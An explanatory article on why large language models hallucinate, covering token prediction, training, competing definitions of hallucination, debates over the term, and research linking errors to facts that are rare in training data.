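# Hallucination in large language models: missing training data, failed recall, and faithfulness to sources

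## What is a hallucination in a language model?

A large language model is a program that generates text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use one to write their replies. It hallucinates when it presents as fact something that is false or that the document it is working from does not support. The term comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there, but a model's hallucination is only a false or unsupported statement, usually in fluent prose. Hallucinations have become less frequent since the first chatbots, but they persist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists producing text free of false statements "with very high reliability" among the things that most experts agree current systems cannot do.

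Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which mainly makes a statistical argument about the origin of such errors. In May 2025, they asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai is the paper's first author and a computer scientist at OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT.

| | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
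| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
| The actual dissertation | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

ChatGPT had the university right, and everything else in the three answers was wrong. None of the models searched the web. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) lists three chatbots with one answer each, although the company's announcement of the paper describes one chatbot giving three answers. Each wrong title would suit a thesis in Kalai's field, and two share words with the real one. ChatGPT's has "online" and "machine learning", and DeepSeek's has "methods in" and "machine learning".

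### How a model produces a title

A model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the word DEEPSEEK, which may reach a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step the model uses the question and the answer so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

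Often several continuations are reasonable. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", where "right", "around" and "back" all fit. Chatbots usually choose the next token partly at random, favoring likelier ones, so the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to give a date only if it knew. It answered 7 March (or 3 July, depending on how one reads "03-07"), 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since the birthday is in autumn.

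The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Some invented numbers show how a false title can be more probable than the true one. In this example, each word is one token, and the model has learned Kalai's field but does not reliably recall his dissertation. For the first word, it might give "Efficient" a probability of 0.05 and "Probabilistic" 0.04, with the rest spread over many other openings. "Efficient" begins a stock phrase, continuing with "Algorithms" at 0.5, "for" at 0.6 and "Learning" at 0.2. Multiplying these gives the four words a probability of 0.003. The real title continues less predictably, with "and" at 0.1 and "on-line" at 0.05, so its first three words have a probability of 0.0002. The false opening is fifteen times as probable as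 the true one, although it is a word longer.

Removing the randomness would not help here, because if the software always took the most likely token, it would produce a wrong title every time. An early wrong token also limits what can follow. Once the title begins with "Boosting", the model computes every later probability given that word, so it can at best produce a plausible but wrong title.

The software never compares the finished sentence with a record of Kalai's career. A token's probability reflects how well it continues the text, judged by the model's training text. Where that training text repeated a fact many times in similar words, the likely continuation is also the true one. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's dissertation title wrong, although the question has the same form as the one about Kalai and the model generates its answer in the same way.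 The first word of a well-learned title might have a probability of 0.95 and each later word a higher one, so other titles are unlikely.

### Training, weights and supplied text

The probabilities come from the model's weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Training sets these weights in two main stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a very large collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly so that the actual next tokens become more probable. The predictions are close to random at first and improve over trillions of tokens. As OpenAI points out, this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers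 turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers and using rewards to make some kinds of response more likely and others less.

Few companies publish training details, but the Allen Institute for AI has released the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Post-training followed in three steps: imitation of example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and is rewarded for good ones. For the larger model, with 32 billion weights, pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the whole Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens,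 less than a hundredth of the pretraining data. Most of the facts such a model can state must therefore come from pretraining.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without documents or search. A question it has to answer this way, such as the one about Kalai's dissertation, is a closed-book question. In *Approach to data and AI*, OpenAI describes its models as "learning machines, not databases", and it states elsewhere that they keep no copies of their training data. The company has legal reasons to prefer that description, since it trains on other people's text, but the relative sizes of models and their training data support it for the collection as a whole. At four bytes per token, the pretraining text of the smaller Olmo 3 model comes to 23.7 terabytes. The model's 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, so the text is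 about 1,700 times the size of the model. Some passages do survive word for word, mainly those that occurred many times, but most of the text has only a faint effect on weights that the model also uses for everything else it can do.

A library catalogue with no entry for a dissertation returns an empty result, but a language model has no equivalent. Whatever the question, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and some token is always the most likely. The model outputs "I don't know" only if training has made that sequence of tokens more probable, at that point in the text, than the beginning of a dissertation title.

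A model can also use text in its input. A user may paste in a contract and ask for a summary, or the surrounding software may run a search and add the results to the input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. It therefore helps to distinguish models from products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and other software. With Carnegie Mellon's catalogue entry in its input, a chatbot could have copied Kalai's title instead of reconstructing it from the model's weights.

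A model can still answer wrongly when the input contains the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 when the correct answer is 1. Two other chatbots did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. The question included the word, so no fact about the world was missing. But the model receives tokens rather than letters, and the token for EEP does not directly show the model which letters it contains. DeepSeek's R1, which generates reasoning text before its answer, got the count right by spelling the word out first.

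### Three things to check an output against

Calling a statement a hallucination implies a comparison with something, and there are three candidates.

Generated text is usually judged against facts about the world. Its agreement with those facts is called factuality, and the three dissertation titles fail this standard. Somebody has to look up the real title to check them.

Generated text can also be checked against a source supplied to the model. Faithfulness is the agreement of the text with that source, whether or not the source is true. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a short biography that wrongly gives 2002 as the year of Kalai's doctorate. A summary that repeats this date is faithful but factually wrong. If the summary instead gives the correct year, 2001, it is unfaithful, because nothing in the biography supports that date. A user who wants to know what the document contains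 could reasonably object to the correction.

A third standard compares output with the training data. According to Kalai and colleagues, a common alternative definition of hallucination is output that has no basis in the training data or the prompt. Output that has such a basis can still be false, because large collections of text contain errors, and a model that repeats a widespread misconception is reproducing its data accurately. A model's training text also stops at some date, and a statement that was true then may be false by the time a user reads it.

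Outsiders can seldom apply the third standard, since most developers do not disclose their training data. Olmo 3 is one exception. Its training data is public, so researchers can search it for the documents behind an answer. Formal classification schemes for hallucinations differ largely in which of the three standards they use, so the same sentence can count as a hallucination in one scheme but not in another.

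### Missing facts and failed recall

A common explanation of factual hallucination is that the model could not produce a fact it needed, so it produced something plausible of the same kind. The fact may have been absent from the training text, or so rare there that it left no usable trace in the weights. Alternatively, the model may have learned the fact but failed to recall it in response to the question.

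Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, call a fact the model never learned an empty shelf and a fact it learned but fails to recall a lost key. In their example, a model is asked which famous band played its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk. The answer is Oasis, but the model may give the wrong name. It may never have learned the fact. But if it can name the club when asked where Oasis first played, the fact must be in its weights in some form. An ordinary test marks the wrong answer the same way in both cases, but an empty shelf calls for more training text or a larger model, while a lost key calls for changes in post-training or in how the model works through a question.

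A language model that gives the wrong title for Kalai's dissertation may have seen the right one in training, even though the fact is obscure and few people write about Kalai. In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe that authors want their work to be found, so a publication's title tends to appear in several places, including the author's web page, a curriculum vitae and other people's reference lists. Titles should therefore be comparatively well covered in training text, yet invented references have been one of the best-known forms of hallucination. The paper suggests that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a simple database filled from the same text. This would be different from missing training data and not quite the same as failed recall, since the text may have contained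 the title and the weights failed to keep it. Three wrong answers aren't enough to show which explanation applies to Kalai's title. Finding out would require searching the training text, or giving the model a passage that normally leads up to the title and seeing whether it completes it.

A missing or unrecalled fact does not by itself explain why a model gives a confident wrong answer, because the model could generate an admission that it doesn't know instead. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three newer chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and any of them could have responded with "I don't know" or a question about where the user had seen the letters. Errors also need another explanation when the answer is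 in the input, as with the Ds in DEEPSEEK or the year in a pasted biography, because the model did not have to recall the fact.

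## What kinds of hallucination have researchers distinguished?

Researchers first classified hallucinations while studying software that translates or summarizes a given text, so they could always check the output against that text. A chatbot answering a closed-book question has no source text, so later researchers compared its answers with facts about the world or with its training data. They often kept the older labels, and the same label can now mean quite different things in two papers.

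### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that computer vision researchers once used "hallucination" for the desirable ability to add plausible detail to an image, for example to sharpen a low-resolution one. In machine translation, the word came to mean a translation unrelated to the original sentence.

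Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied systems that summarized a BBC news article in one sentence. They counted any part of a summary that the article did not support as a hallucination, and they distinguished two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the article.

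One of their articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. One system's summary referred to "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic error because it combines a name and an office from the article in a way the article does not support. Another system changed Goldsmith's first name to Nigel, which is extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article. A third system gave the year of the election as 2016, which is correct but also extrinsic because the article does not mention the year.

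The distinction was meant to help explain why summarizers fail. Maynez and colleagues suspected that intrinsic errors come from a poor internal representation of the document, and extrinsic errors from a system generating text much as it would without the document. They called true additions "factual hallucinations". One example is the year 2016, which the journalist's own summary of the Goldsmith article also included. They argued that such additions are acceptable when they improve a summary, but their annotators found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

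Ji and colleagues extended the two labels to dialogue, translation and other tasks, and their definitions became standard. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If an article on COVID-19 vaccines does not mention China and the summary adds that China has started clinical trials, the addition is extrinsic, whether or not it is true.

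This already changed the meaning slightly. The Goldsmith article neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that Khan was a former mayor, so the error that Maynez and colleagues called intrinsic would be extrinsic on a strict reading of the later definition. Both versions are practical because an annotator needs only the source and the output to apply them.

### Factuality and faithfulness errors

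A closed-book answer has no source to contradict. Ji and colleagues noted that work on question answering already treated world knowledge as the source, and chatbots soon made closed-book questions common. According to *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023), recent work on large language models used "hallucination" only for false or unverifiable statements, so a true addition to a summary no longer counted.

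Two surveys then classified hallucinations with chatbots in mind. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, distinguished conflicts with the user's input, the model's own earlier output and established world knowledge. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), by Huang and colleagues, used two broad classes, factuality and faithfulness. A factuality hallucination contradicts known facts or is an invented claim that nobody can verify. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the model's own reasoning.

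*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives examples of these subtypes. Saying that Jeddah is the capital of Saudi Arabia contradicts a known fact, and saying that Sarah Collins was the first person on Mars is a fabrication. A model that is asked to translate a sentence into Arabic and replies with a different English sentence has not followed its instructions. A model that calculates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50 has made a logical error.

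The scheme covers most of what can go wrong in a chatbot's reply, and surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still use it. However, its categories are loose. The Mars claim also contradicts a known fact, since nobody has been there. The arithmetic error doesn't conflict with any document, so "faithfulness" here covers much more than agreement with a source. Only errors about the supplied context are failures of faithfulness in that narrower sense.

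Researchers also still use the older labels, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but they don't always compare the model's output against the same thing. Alansari and Luqman, for example, call it an intrinsic hallucination when a model names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, although the user supplied no document and the answer contradicts only the facts.

### HalluLens and the training data

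Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, objected to merging hallucination with factual error. Three of them, Yejin Bang, Ziwei Ji and Pascale Fung, had also worked on the 2022 survey, and they kept its two labels but changed what both referred to:

- An extrinsic hallucination is output that is not consistent with the training data, and that the input neither supports nor refutes.
- An intrinsic hallucination is output that is not consistent with the input, either because it contradicts the input or because the input does not support it.

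These definitions treat factual error as a separate problem. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. The answer "Tokyo" is wrong, since Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. The answer "Cape Town" is an extrinsic hallucination, since that city has never hosted the Games. Suppose instead that the user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination, even though Paris did host the Games.

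Bang and colleagues drew this distinction for two reasons. First, the truth about the world can be controversial or hard to establish, whereas the training data and the input are definite bodies of text. Second, the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge will hallucinate less without knowing more, and a model with access to a search engine can give facts newer than its training data.

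Because outsiders rarely have the training data, Bang and colleagues assumed that developers had trained their models on Wikipedia. They used a language model to generate 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and counted every wrong answer as an extrinsic hallucination. This amounts to a closed-book factuality test restricted to facts that the model has probably seen. It can also misapply the definition, under which an answer is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. If a web page in that data contained the same mistake as the model's answer, the test would still wrongly count the answer as a hallucination.

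### What happens when the meanings mix

The 2022 survey classifies an unsupported addition to a summary as extrinsic, while HalluLens classifies it as intrinsic and uses "extrinsic" mostly for wrong answers to questions that come with no document. Rates of extrinsic hallucination under the two definitions therefore measure different abilities. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave wrong answers to 45% of the Wikipedia questions that it attempted, but its hallucination rate was 1.5% on a public leaderboard for summaries of news articles. A reader who applied the survey's definition to the 45% figure would wrongly conclude that GPT-4o often adds unsupported claims to summaries.

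Better recall can move the two rates in opposite directions. If a model recalls 2016 from its training and correctly adds it to a summary of the Goldsmith article, its extrinsic rate in the older sense rises. The same ability to recall facts lowers its extrinsic rate on the HalluLens questions.

Both meanings remain in use. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the source-based sense and found that extrinsic hallucinations were generally more severe than intrinsic ones. On technology topics, for example, their mean scores were 83 and 72 respectively. The paper's explanation is that extrinsic errors are easy to provoke, either by loosening the requirement to keep to the source or by asking for elaboration that the source cannot support. Neither method depends on a gap in the model's knowledge, so the result has no bearing on missing training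 data.

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) takes its extrinsic test from HalluLens and tests intrinsic hallucination with questions that a supplied passage cannot answer. Under the 2022 definitions, many answers to such questions would be extrinsic, because the passage neither supports nor contradicts them. *Text Generation* (2024) counts a contradiction of the training data as intrinsic rather than extrinsic, along with a contradiction of the input. To compare two hallucination rates, a reader has to look up what each paper checked its outputs against.

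### Four hard cases

The schemes classify plain errors, such as a wrong date in a summary, in the same way, but they differ on statements that meet one standard and fail another. The table shows four such cases, the last three of which assume that the user supplied no document. The last column comes from *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses the factuality and faithfulness split but adds a category for answers that are right by chance.

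| | Ji and colleagues | *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* | Bang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True detail absent from the source | Extrinsic | Faithfulness error | Intrinsic | Faithfulness error, if the instructions ruled out additions |
| Popular myth from the training data | Not covered | Factuality error | Not a hallucination | Factual hallucination |
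| Fact that was true when training ended | Not covered | Factuality error | Not a hallucination | Factual hallucination |
| Lucky correct guess | Not covered | Not a hallucination | Extrinsic, if the training data lacks the fact | "Procedural" hallucination, if the training data lacks the fact |

The year 2016 in the Goldsmith summary is an example of a true detail that most of the schemes can treat as a hallucination, though they disagree about the kind. Many users would welcome the addition.

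A model may repeat a popular myth, such as the claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb. Bang and colleagues attribute such errors to noise in the training data, so they class TruthfulQA, a well-known test built around common misconceptions, as a test of factuality. Other researchers often use it to measure hallucination. The distinction makes little difference to users, who get a wrong answer that sounds confident either way, but it matters a good deal to developers, because training the model to recall its data better would not remove the myth and might entrench it. Outdated answers, such as naming Tokyo as the host of the latest Olympics, raise the same issue, except that the training text was correct when it was written.

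Lucky guesses are the hardest hallucinations to detect. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed Adam Kalai's birthday correctly, an ordinary test would have marked the answer correct. Li and colleagues call this a procedural hallucination, which they define as a response in which every statement is true but no true statement in the training data supports any of them.

The definition has some odd consequences. If a model combines facts from two training documents and validly infers a third, no single item supports the conclusion, so the inference is a hallucination if the definition is read literally. Now suppose that Kalai's birthday was in the training data, but the model failed to recall it and guessed correctly. The guess is not a hallucination under this definition or the one in HalluLens, because both depend on whether the training data supports the answer, not on how the model arrived at it.

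Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace such disagreements to choices that researchers usually leave unstated. In their example, a model reads a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on factual questions might accept it as true. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation specify a reference that determines what is true, which part of it the model can see, and which information prevails in a conflict. An output is then a hallucination if any of its claims is false according to that reference and conflict rule. They argue that a claim that a method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is hard to interpret unless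 these choices are stated.

Their proposal makes the choices explicit but does not settle the disagreement. It labels each claim true, false or unknown, and an output is a hallucination only if it contains a false claim. An addition that the source neither supports nor contradicts would normally be unknown. To count it as a hallucination, as Ji and colleagues do, an evaluator must assume that the source is complete, so that anything missing from it is false. A claim that is correct only by luck is labelled true, so it never counts as a hallucination.

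### The dispute over the word

Ji and colleagues defended borrowing the term "hallucination" from psychology, arguing that hallucinated text, like a hallucinated perception, seems to rest on something real. Critics reply that a language model does not perceive anything. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has called the term "appalling" because it treats software as a person and makes plain errors look like quirks. Several alternative terms have supporters.

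"Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that a patient produces to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. It suits models better than "hallucination" in one respect, since it concerns memory and speech instead of perception. But *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the clinical sense implies missing or inaccessible knowledge, which would cover only some of a model's errors. Miscounting a letter in DEEPSEEK, for example, involves no gap in memory about the world. Calling every error a confabulation would also presuppose why the model erred. Kim and colleagues use "hallucination" for confident errors in general and "confabulation" only for those that persist however the question is phrased.

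In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of researchers chose the term "fabrication". It is plain and needs no medical analogy, but in everyday use it often suggests deliberate invention. Researchers have also given it narrower meanings. Huang and colleagues, for example, use it for a factual claim that nobody can verify, as opposed to one that contradicts known facts.

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued for the term "bullshit" instead of "hallucination". They took the word from Harry Frankfurt, who described a bullshitter as indifferent to the truth, unlike a liar, who cares about it enough to hide it. On their view, a language model produces true and false statements by the same process, without regard to which is which, so a special word for the false ones misleadingly suggests that something went wrong only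 there. They do not claim that the model intends to deceive, and they distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires no such intention, from the "hard" kind.

The argument about the process is sound, but "bullshit" applies equally to correct answers, so anyone who wants to count errors still needs a word for the incorrect ones. The claim that a model's true statements are true only by accident is also too strong for facts that the training text repeated often, such as the title of Einstein's dissertation. Indifference is a human attitude, so the complaint about treating software as a person still applies. Emily Bender and Nanna Inie have proposed the neutral term "undesirable output", but that would also include rude or badly formatted replies.

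### Classifying by symptom or by cause

Most of these schemes classify hallucinations by how an output differs from some reference, rather than by what caused the difference. If a model gives the wrong college for a US senator, that is a factuality error whether the training data lacked the right college, contained a wrong one, or contained the right one but the model failed to produce it. A count of factuality errors therefore cannot show how many come from missing data or failed recall.

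HalluLens partly separates hallucinations by cause. It pairs its Wikipedia questions with questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Models lack knowledge of these things because there are no facts to learn, so any description they give is made up. GPT-4o treated such inventions as real in 42% of cases and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did so in 7%.

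In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) classified errors by their relation to the training data. In a Type A error, the correct fact was in the data. In a Type B error, the data contained a false statement or a fact that the model took out of context. In a Type C error, the data contained neither. An error can be both A and B, for instance when the data includes both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and claims on conspiracy sites that he was born in Kenya. Popular myths and outdated facts would fall under Type B. Lucky guesses would not be classified, because the researchers traced only statements that had failed a check.

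They searched large text collections for the origin of several kinds of error, and the pattern varied from task to task:

- **Software packages.** Asked for Python programs, models sometimes import packages that do not exist. Depending on the model, between 38% and 72% of the invented names appeared in the collections. Some belonged to files within a single project, and others to packages since withdrawn. These are Type B errors, in which the model took a real name out of its setting.
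- **Senators' colleges.** Where models gave a senator the wrong college, the right one was commonly in the data searched for the Llama models, which makes these Type A errors.
- **Impossible meetings.** The researchers asked about famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. When a model described such a meeting, the two names had rarely appeared together in any document, so the training text is unlikely to have suggested it.

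These results are evidence against any single explanation of hallucination, but the attributions are rough. Of the models whose invented packages the researchers traced, only OLMo had public training data. For the others, they searched collections that the developers might have used. Finding a matching name in a collection does not prove that the model learned it from there.

Type A is the category closest to failed recall, but a model may not have learned a fact that was in its training data. A Type A error can therefore be either what Calderon and colleagues call a "lost key", a fact the model learned but failed to recall, or an "empty shelf", a fact it never learned. Telling the two apart requires asking the model further questions.

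## Do models hallucinate more about facts that are rare in their training data?

Language models make more errors about long-tail facts, meaning facts that few training documents mention. Researchers have found this pattern in models of very different sizes and in several languages, and experiments that alter the training text show that the number of mentions is one of the causes. Hallucination here means making false statements about the world. Models also get common facts wrong, for instance when they give an even more common association instead of the right answer, or when the training text was false.

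### Counting relevant documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, made one of the first large counts of the training documents relevant to individual questions. They counted a document as relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. They used software to find the people, places and other things named in 2.1 terabytes of text, then put closed-book trivia questions to models trained on some of that text. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of questions with about 10,000. Each test question followed four answered examples, which encourages a model to answer rather than abstain, so most of the failures were probably false answers.

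The counts are rough. In a hand check of 300 documents counted as relevant, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. But simpler counts did worse. When two names, such as Dante and Florence, appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them no longer predicted accuracy, so what matters is how often the text connects the two rather than how famous either is.

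Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. Models given the right Wikipedia paragraph followed the same trend, so questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves.

A correlation could have another cause, so Kandpal and colleagues also changed the training text. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web pages. They then sampled 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. Both models did poorly on the rare ones, so the deletion made little difference there.

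This is causal evidence, but imperfect, because deleting about 30% of C4 also shortened the second model's training run. The comparison covered only questions whose documents had been deleted, so its result combines the effect of the missing facts with the general effect of the shorter run.

### Popularity and model size

Researchers without access to a model's training text cannot count the documents that mention a fact. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues instead used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. They built PopQA, 14,000 questions generated from the database Wikidata, covering 16 kinds of relation such as a person's occupation or a film's director. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects.

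Page views measure what people read, not what a model trained on, so this evidence is only correlational. Some correct answers were probably guesses, too. For example, popularity made little difference to accuracy on questions about countries, because a name often gives a clue to the country. Accuracy on rare subjects can therefore overstate how many rare facts a model has learned.

The two studies disagree about whether larger models help with rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found that size mainly improved answers about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular ones, a model with 20 billion parameters scored 16%, barely below GPT-3. Kandpal and colleagues, who measured rarity by counting relevant documents, found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size and considered this a large benefit. But their trend line implied that BLOOM would need more than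 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ for long-tail questions, so the estimates support little beyond the conclusion that the model would have to be impractically large.

Calderon and colleagues find that frontier models have often encoded rare facts that they fail to recall, so such extrapolations from the models of 2022 no longer hold in one respect. Models are still less accurate on rare facts than on common ones, however. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a small model whose training collection is public. Without supporting text, the model was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 verified documents as on those whose answers appeared in 1 to 5. Accuracy also generally rose with frequency when the model had supporting text in its input, unlike in Kandpal and colleagues'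 test with supplied paragraphs. Familiarity with a fact may therefore help a model use a source as well as answer without one.

The name a question uses for its subject can also affect accuracy. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), the open model Pythia-12B was more accurate when its training text mentioned the subject often and when the question used a common name for it. How often the subject appeared was the stronger predictor.

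### How many exposures does a fact need?

Researchers can isolate the effect of repetition by inventing facts and inserting them into the training text a chosen number of times. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,048 such facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared up to 1,000 times per language, in varied documents, and the researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions that were not in the training text. With no exposures, accuracy was around chance. It rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 20 to 100 would help about as much as going from 200 to 1,000.

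This is stronger causal evidence than the deletion experiment, because nothing else in the training text could have taught the model about Cultramive. It also shows that a raw count of exposures can mislead, because exposures in another language help much less. In models trained on English and Arabic, an exposure in the other language helped only 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question at 360 million parameters, and 5.9% as much at 7 billion. A fact that is common in Arabic text can therefore be of little help to the model when it answers in English.

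No fixed number of exposures is enough, because models also forget. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that each encounter with a fact raises its probability a little and that later training on other text erodes the gain. A frequently mentioned fact appears again before the gain has faded, but a rare one may not. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a way to control this process, tested on a model with about a billion parameters. During training, software measured how well the model had learned some fictional knowledge and adjusted the number of paraphrases it inserted over the next 1,000 steps, and the finished model had acquired the knowledge.

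The timing and variety of a fact's appearances in training also matter. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts as a model learned and forgot them, and concluded that frequency alone did not determine the outcome. The point at which a fact first appeared may also have played a part. Chang and colleagues found that models trained on duplicated text forgot faster. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that in later training of two Qwen3 models, repeating one statement often produced answers that were approximately right but not exact. Varied restatements made the fact easier to use in new questions. Copies of one text are therefore probably less useful for training than the same number of independent accounts.

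### How much can a model hold?

Rare facts also have to share a model's limited storage capacity with other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, giving each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Every birth date came from a list of 67,200, so specifying one takes about 16 bits (log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16). They used a trained model's accuracy on such details to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

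Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, across model sizes and designs. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. A birth date therefore takes up the capacity of about eight parameters after 1,000 exposures and sixteen after 100. Every statement of a fact counts as an exposure, so a single pass through a large web collection can include a great many exposures to a fact such as the capital of the United States.

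At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which is more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. That capacity assumes the model sees each fact 1,000 times in training, but real training text does not repeat every fact that often, and it contains much else. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were "junk" with little useful knowledge, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Even at 1,000 exposures, capacity with junk was lower by a factor of 1.3 than at 100 exposures without it.

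Starting every useful passage with a special marker, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org", reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. The model learned which kind of text was worth storing without anyone telling it. Whether a model stores a rare fact can therefore depend on the other text in its training data as well as on how often the fact appears.

Later estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites one estimate that puts capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter and another that memorizing all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Even large models could therefore still lack the capacity to store the most obscure facts.

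### Three stages of learning

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to track learning over time. Their main model was small, with 44 million parameters, not counting its token tables. They tested it on each person using sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, so repeating a memorized sentence would not help.

The model learned in three stages. It first learned general statistics, such as how common each university was. Its performance then stopped improving for a long time, at the best level possible from those statistics alone. After this plateau, it began to connect particular names with particular details. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which fits the idea that a model must encounter the same person several times before it can detect that the details belong to that person.

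An uneven population shortened the plateau. When a few people appeared very often, the model developed the mechanism for looking up details sooner and could then use it for everyone else. But once the model began learning about individuals, it learned the rarest people most slowly, which held back its overall progress. Zucchet and colleagues got better results by training on a small group first and adding everyone else later. An uneven distribution of facts, like the one on the web, may therefore help a model start learning but leave many rare facts poorly learned at the end of training.

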